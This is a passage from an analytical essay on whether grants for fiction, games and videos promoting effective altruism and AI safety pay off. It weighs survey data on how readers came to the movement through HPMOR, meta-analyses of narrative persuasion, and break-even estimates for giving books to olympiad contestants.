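A novel is especially hard to hand over to another funder. In the same round, the managers advised Roam Research, which makes a note-taking tool, to seek outside money, and it soon raised some from investors. A novelist would normally turn to a publisher, but publishers pay for books they expect to sell, and this one was meant to explain ideas. Also, if Dixon-Luinenburg's costs stayed the same, the two grants covered only about seven months of the year she thought a novel would take, so she would probably have had to look for new money with an unfinished manuscript.

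### Later grants for creative work

Habryka remained interested in fiction. A writer whose protagonists were effective altruists commented on *Apply to Effective Altruism Funds now*, a later call for applications from EA Funds, to ask whether editing and publicity would be a good use of a grant. Habryka replied that he was "reasonably excited about fiction". Another commenter largely agreed but wanted to see a record of successful writing first, since Yudkowsky had been a popular blogger before he wrote HPMOR. This condition is sensible because it at least addresses the risk that nobody reads the book.

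Underwood met it. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists a $15,000 grant to him in February 2022 for a science fiction or fantasy novel based on the effective altruism community. That was about 0.1% of the $12.16 million the Fund paid out over those 16 months. In *I'm writing a novel to promote EA*, he wrote that he had received an "ACX plus grant" through a programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander, and that it would let him take three to five months off other work. This was possibly the same money.

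Underwood planned to have sympathetic characters voice the usual objections to effective altruism, such as that people should seek systemic change or put their own community first. This partly addresses the problem of fictional evidence, since readers at least hear the other side. To find readers, he planned to post chapters free on two popular fiction sites and sell the complete book online. *EA novel published on Amazon*, a later post apparently by Underwood, announced the novel's release. The grant therefore seems to have produced a finished book for less than the Fund spent on Dixon-Luinenburg, although the book's sales and influence are unknown.

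Prizes are another way to pay for fiction. The EA Forum's *Effective altruism art and fiction* page links to the winning entries of a creative writing contest from December 2021. Judges can read an entry before awarding any money, so they don't risk paying for a story that never gets written. But few writers could afford to spend a year on a novel in the hope of winning.

The Fund took that risk with the $100,000 video game criticised in *Review of past grants*. In the comments, the manager who had evaluated the grant, apparently Habryka, said he still considered games a promising way to explain AI safety, but that this one was bad in retrospect and he probably wouldn't fund it again. He added that money had been unusually plentiful in 2022 and that most early-stage projects fail. Another manager believed the developer had put in the promised hours, but was not excited about such grants because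 the few "speculative advocacy" projects the Fund had supported had rarely worked out.

The debate then turned to whether even a successful game would have been worth the money. A sceptic cited a game about paperclips that conveys ideas about AI risk and that more than 450,000 people played in its first 11 days. The sceptic thought it was fun and faithful to the ideas, but knew of nobody who had gone into AI safety because of it. The evaluator knew several people who had discovered safety ideas through the game and guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000. Another commenter had played it 6 to 12 months before reading *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on AI risk, and said the game had made the book's ideas easier to absorb. A story or game might therefore have a real effect by preparing people for a later argument, but that effect would be very hard to trace.

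One commenter argued that nobody can reliably predict whether a piece of creative work will catch on, but that there should be little risk of it never getting made. A manager conceded that paying for the game in stages might have been better, though agreeing on criteria for each stage could double the time it takes to evaluate an application. The Fund had done something similar with Dixon-Luinenburg in 2019, when it paid for a trial and looked at drafts before paying again.

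Creative projects now face stiffer competition for the Fund's money. According to Bergal and colleagues, the Fund raised its standard at the end of 2022, and the new standard would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) report in *May 2023 to March 2024* that the Fund accepted 37% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023, but 19% over the next 11 months.

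## What evidence shows that stories recruit or persuade, and how much would they need to achieve?

Habryka knew people who had joined the movement because of HPMOR, and surveys have found others. Experiments also show that stories can change attitudes. But neither kind of evidence shows how many of a book's readers go on to do something different with their lives, which is what a funder needs to know. A funder can, however, calculate how many would have to do so to justify a grant. For the olympiad books that number is very low, which makes the gift look better than its critics thought, but also means that hardly anyone could have observed whether it had succeeded.

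### How many people came through HPMOR?

The EA Survey is a regular questionnaire for the effective altruism movement. In 2019, 2,137 people answered a question about where they had first heard of the movement. Moss reported in *EA Survey 2019* that 9.6% chose LessWrong, the same share as the careers charity 80,000 Hours, while 14% chose a personal contact. HPMOR was not an option, but 58 of the people who chose LessWrong added details, and 24% of those, about 14 people, mentioned the novel.

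If those 58 were typical of everyone who chose LessWrong, about 49 respondents came through HPMOR, or 2.3% of the total. About 49 people also mentioned *Doing Good Better*, William MacAskill's non-fiction introduction to the movement, when they explained which book had introduced them. The HPMOR estimate rests on only 14 people, so the true figure could easily be 30 or 70.

The novel seems to matter less for newer members. Moss found that LessWrong had clearly declined as a way into the movement, and by 2024 only about 5 of the 111 people who named a particular book as their introduction chose HPMOR, against 33 for *Doing Good Better*. Others still mentioned HPMOR under LessWrong. The novel was once a major source of LessWrong readers. A commenter found in one of the site's early surveys that almost half the respondents had come from either HPMOR or Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky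 used to write. That is unsurprising, since the novel's author founded the site, and it doesn't show how many of these readers went on to work on anything.

The Fund cared most about people who work on the long-term future, and HPMOR appears to be more important among them than among effective altruists in general. In late 2020, Open Philanthropy ran an invitation-only survey of 217 people, most of whom its staff or advisers expected to have especially valuable careers. Rose, who wrote up the results, read each person's account of how they first encountered effective altruism or related ideas such as rationality, and sorted the accounts by source. The share who had come through LessWrong and HPMOR was somewhat larger than in that year's EA Survey.

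Part of this difference may come from how Rose sorted the responses. If a friend had casually recommended HPMOR and the respondent had loved it, Rose credited the book and not the friend, but admitted that this might have been a mistake. Someone filling in the EA Survey could have ticked "personal contact" for the same experience.

Open Philanthropy also asked respondents how much each of 34 organisations, bodies of writing and meeting places had helped or hindered them. Yudkowsky's works were among the strongest influences on several measures, along with 80,000 Hours, CEA and the works of Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer. No influence received more than 10% of the total points, though the best received about 40 times as many as the worst. "Yudkowsky's works" includes his essays as well as his novel, so the result is weak evidence about fiction in particular. Respondents were more likely to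 report bad effects from influences linked to the rationality community than from others.

The survey is stronger evidence for Habryka's choice of audience. The median respondent first encountered these ideas at 20, and 27% had done so by 18. On average, respondents said that 16 would have been the best age for them, which is about the age of Olympiad contestants.

### What the surveys leave out

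Rose called the survey "primarily data about success stories". Readers who gave up on HPMOR, or enjoyed it but never got involved, would not have received an invitation. The EA Survey has a similar gap. According to Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, people who found the movement through different sources may have dropped out at different rates, which would distort comparisons between those sources. Both surveys therefore miss all the readers who never joined and some of those who did.

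Survey answers also can't show who would have joined anyway. A mathematically minded teenager who enjoys HPMOR might well have found one of the movement's blogs or a university group a few years later. Rose noticed that 13 of the 217 respondents had discovered two parts of the movement separately, for example LessWrong and GiveWell, and only later learned that they were connected. The survey had not asked about this, so Rose guessed that the real number was much higher. These people would probably still have joined if they had missed one route, though perhaps later.

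More recent feedback from Russia has the same weakness. According to *What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR*, a post by the people giving away the Russian edition, more than half of those who rated the books gave them 10 out of 10. But these winners had asked for the books, and people who abandon a novel seldom rate it. A high rating also doesn't mean a reader's plans have changed. One former IMO medallist has written that HPMOR was part of the reason they went into AI safety, but another saw no value in giving it to possible researchers.

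### Do stories change people's minds?

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers assign the story at random. Braddock and Dillard's *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions* (2016) pooled studies of people's views after exposure to a story. Exposure had a correlation of 0.17 with beliefs that agreed with the story and 0.19 with attitudes that did, each based on more than 7,000 participants. A correlation of 0.17 means roughly that the average person who got the story agreed with it more strongly than 63% of the people who didn't get it. For behaviour, the correlation was 0.23, but this came from only five studies with 978 participants. Results were mixed on whether it matters that a story is fictional.

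*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) is a larger analysis of films, television and radio. It combined 77 experiments with 24,380 participants in 12 countries. In 63 of them, the comparison group got nothing or an unrelated programme. The stories moved attitudes by 0.28 standard deviations, beliefs by 0.32, intentions by 0.30 and behaviour by 0.21. (A standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another.) Effects were about as large after a delay as immediately afterwards, and some experiments still found changes months or years later.

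There are good reasons to expect a smaller effect from a printed novel about existential risk. Most of the experiments dealt with health or prejudice, and stories worked especially well against prejudice. Effects were also smaller in field experiments than in laboratories and online, where researchers can make sure that people pay attention, which nobody does for a teenager reading four hardbacks at home. Print may also persuade less than other media. In *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, a meta-analysis of health stories covering 25 studies and 9,330 people, the overall correlation was 0.063, and printed stories had no significant effect. But anyone who finishes HPMOR has spent far longer with its characters than a film's audience spends with theirs.

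Habryka also thought fiction could do things that non-fiction couldn't, but the evidence for this is thinner. Rahmani and colleagues found 14 comparisons between a story and a non-narrative message with the same content. The stories did slightly better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. In another set of 14 studies, however, stories changed attitudes and intentions more than non-narrative messages did, both immediately and after a delay, though they did no better at changing beliefs.

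Rahmani and colleagues suggest that stories' main advantage may be that they attract large and varied audiences. This fits the Kyiv organisers' enthusiasm for HPMOR but is less encouraging for a new novel, which would lack that advantage if few people read it.

The same analysis offers a partial answer to Ben West's question about why *Crystal Society* had recruited so few people. It found that stories written to educate and stories written to entertain had similar effects on the people who watched or heard them. If the same is true of novels, a book openly about AI alignment may persuade its readers as well as HPMOR does but recruit fewer people because it has fewer readers.

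### How many careers would pay for the books?

If 20% of the 650 contestants read HPMOR because of the gift, it has 130 readers. If a funder values one additional career in reducing existential risk at $500,000, the gift needs to produce 0.056 careers on average to be worth its $28,000 cost. That is about one career change for every 2,300 readers. The 20% and $500,000 figures are illustrative.

In general, the share of readers who have to change path is the cost per copy divided by the product of the share of recipients who read the book and the value of a career. This share doesn't depend on the number of copies, so a small gift has to meet the same standard as a large one.

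The answer moves a lot with the assumptions. The table changes one at a time and then all three together.

| Assumption | Careers needed on average | Readers per career change | Chance of no career change at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.056 | 2,300 | 95% |
| A career is worth $50,000 | 0.56 | 230 | 57% |
| The book puts one person off for every three it gains | 0.084 | 1,550 | 92% |
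| The next-best grant returns $3 for every dollar | 0.168 | 770 | 85% |
| All three | 2.52 | 52 | 8% |

The third row assumes that the person put off would otherwise have had an equally valuable career, so the gains must be 50% larger to offset the loss. The fourth row matters because the Fund had other uses for its money, so merely breaking even would have been a poor result. It is unknown how the private donor who eventually paid would otherwise have used the money.

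It is not clear that HPMOR causes even one career change per 2,300 readers. The EA Survey allows a very rough check, assuming that 300,000 people had read the novel, that the survey reached a fifth of the movement, and that a fifth of the members who came through HPMOR changed career because of it. The 49 respondents estimated earlier would then represent 245 members and 49 career changes, or one change for every 6,100 readers. Contestants would have to be between two and three times as responsive as ordinary readers for the gift to break even in the starting case. That is believable given their age and ability, even though ordinary readers chose the book and contestants didn't. If a career is worth only $50,000, contestants would have to be more than 25 times as responsive, which is not believable.

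The experiments on persuasion are more encouraging, but applying them to career choice is a large extrapolation. Suppose one contestant in 1,000 would go into this work anyway, and people's inclination towards it follows a bell curve. A book that raised every reader's inclination by 0.11 standard deviations would then add one career per 2,300 readers, as the starting case requires, because a small shift in the average makes a big difference at the far end of the curve. That shift is about half the effect on behaviour that Rahmani and colleagues found. But agreeing with a radio drama about health, or even acting on its advice once, is much easier than choosing a career.

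If the organisers in Kyiv gave sets to all 112 medallists and 20% read them, there were about 22 new readers. At the break-even rate, the chance that none of these readers changed career is about 99%, so the Fund would have learned almost nothing by tracking their careers. Asking the medallists whether they had read the book would have been a much more useful follow-up. With replies from all 112, the organisers could have estimated the share of readers to within about seven percentage points, and that share is one of the most important unknowns in the calculation.

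The Russian distribution is a better place to look for career changes because it has reached about 1,500 olympiad winners, and its organizers can still contact many of them. If all 1,500 had read the book, a rate of one in 230 would mean six or seven career changes, while a rate of one in 2,300 would probably mean one at most. Researchers could use a survey to distinguish between these rates, but they would still need to compare the winners with similar students who never got the book.

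### Why a new novel is a different bet

Giving HPMOR to each additional contestant costs about $43. A new novel costs the same to write however many people read it, and an online edition costs almost nothing to distribute. If Dixon-Luinenburg received $40,000 in total, her book had to produce 0.08 careers at $500,000 per career. Each reader would need, on average, a 1 in 1,250 chance of changing career path if the book had 100 readers, or a 1 in 1.25 million chance if it had 100,000.

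Readership therefore matters most, and it is extremely uneven. An ordinary novel of this kind might find 100 readers and a rare success 300,000. If one in 100 succeeds, the average readership is about 3,100, and one reader in 39,000 has to change career. Almost all the value in that case comes from the small chance of a success. If only one in 10,000 succeeds, the average falls to 130 and the requirement rises to one reader in 1,600.

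This is why Habryka's list of successes could not settle the matter. The answer also depends on whether the author finishes the book and who reads it. A one-in-two chance of finishing would double the required rate. Readers who already belong to the movement increase the total number of readers without adding many new careers.

### Would videos have been a better buy?

The Long-Term Future Fund also backed Robert Miles's videos in the April round. At Sempere's estimate of seven cents a view, $28,000 would have bought 400,000 views. In the starting case, the same money spent on HPMOR would have gained 130 readers, at $215 each.

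Views and readers can't be compared directly, so it makes more sense to compare the cost per hour of attention. If each view lasts five minutes, 400,000 views come to about 33,000 hours, at 84 cents an hour. At 40 pages an hour, HPMOR takes 50 hours to read, so 130 readers who finish it spend 6,500 hours, at $4.30 an hour. On these assumptions, an hour of a reader's attention costs about five times as much as an hour of a viewer's.

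It could still be worth more, because olympiad contestants are much more likely than the average viewer to become exceptional researchers. Fifty hours with one book may also change a person in a way that short visits by 600 different people do not. But the videos are about alignment, whereas HPMOR leaves readers to connect scientific reasoning to existential risk themselves. Miles could also see within weeks which videos people were watching and adjust the next one.

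Surveys show that non-fiction podcasts can also bring many people into effective altruism. Rethink Priorities found that 15.2% of people who got involved in 2020 had first heard of effective altruism on a podcast, and 59% of the podcast listeners who gave details credited Sam Harris, an American podcaster. This suggests that Harris introduced about 9% of that year's newcomers, several times HPMOR's estimated share of the 2019 respondents. Only about 2% of the people in Open Philanthropy's survey had come through podcasts, but Rose attributed this to the survey missing people who had joined recently.

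The videos were the safer purchase. The books could have matched them if contestants' attention was worth five times as much as ordinary viewers', which is a modest requirement. But that figure assumes that a fifth of the contestants read all 2,000 pages. If only 5% did, each hour of reading would cost about $17, and contestants' attention would have to be worth 20 times as much as viewers'.
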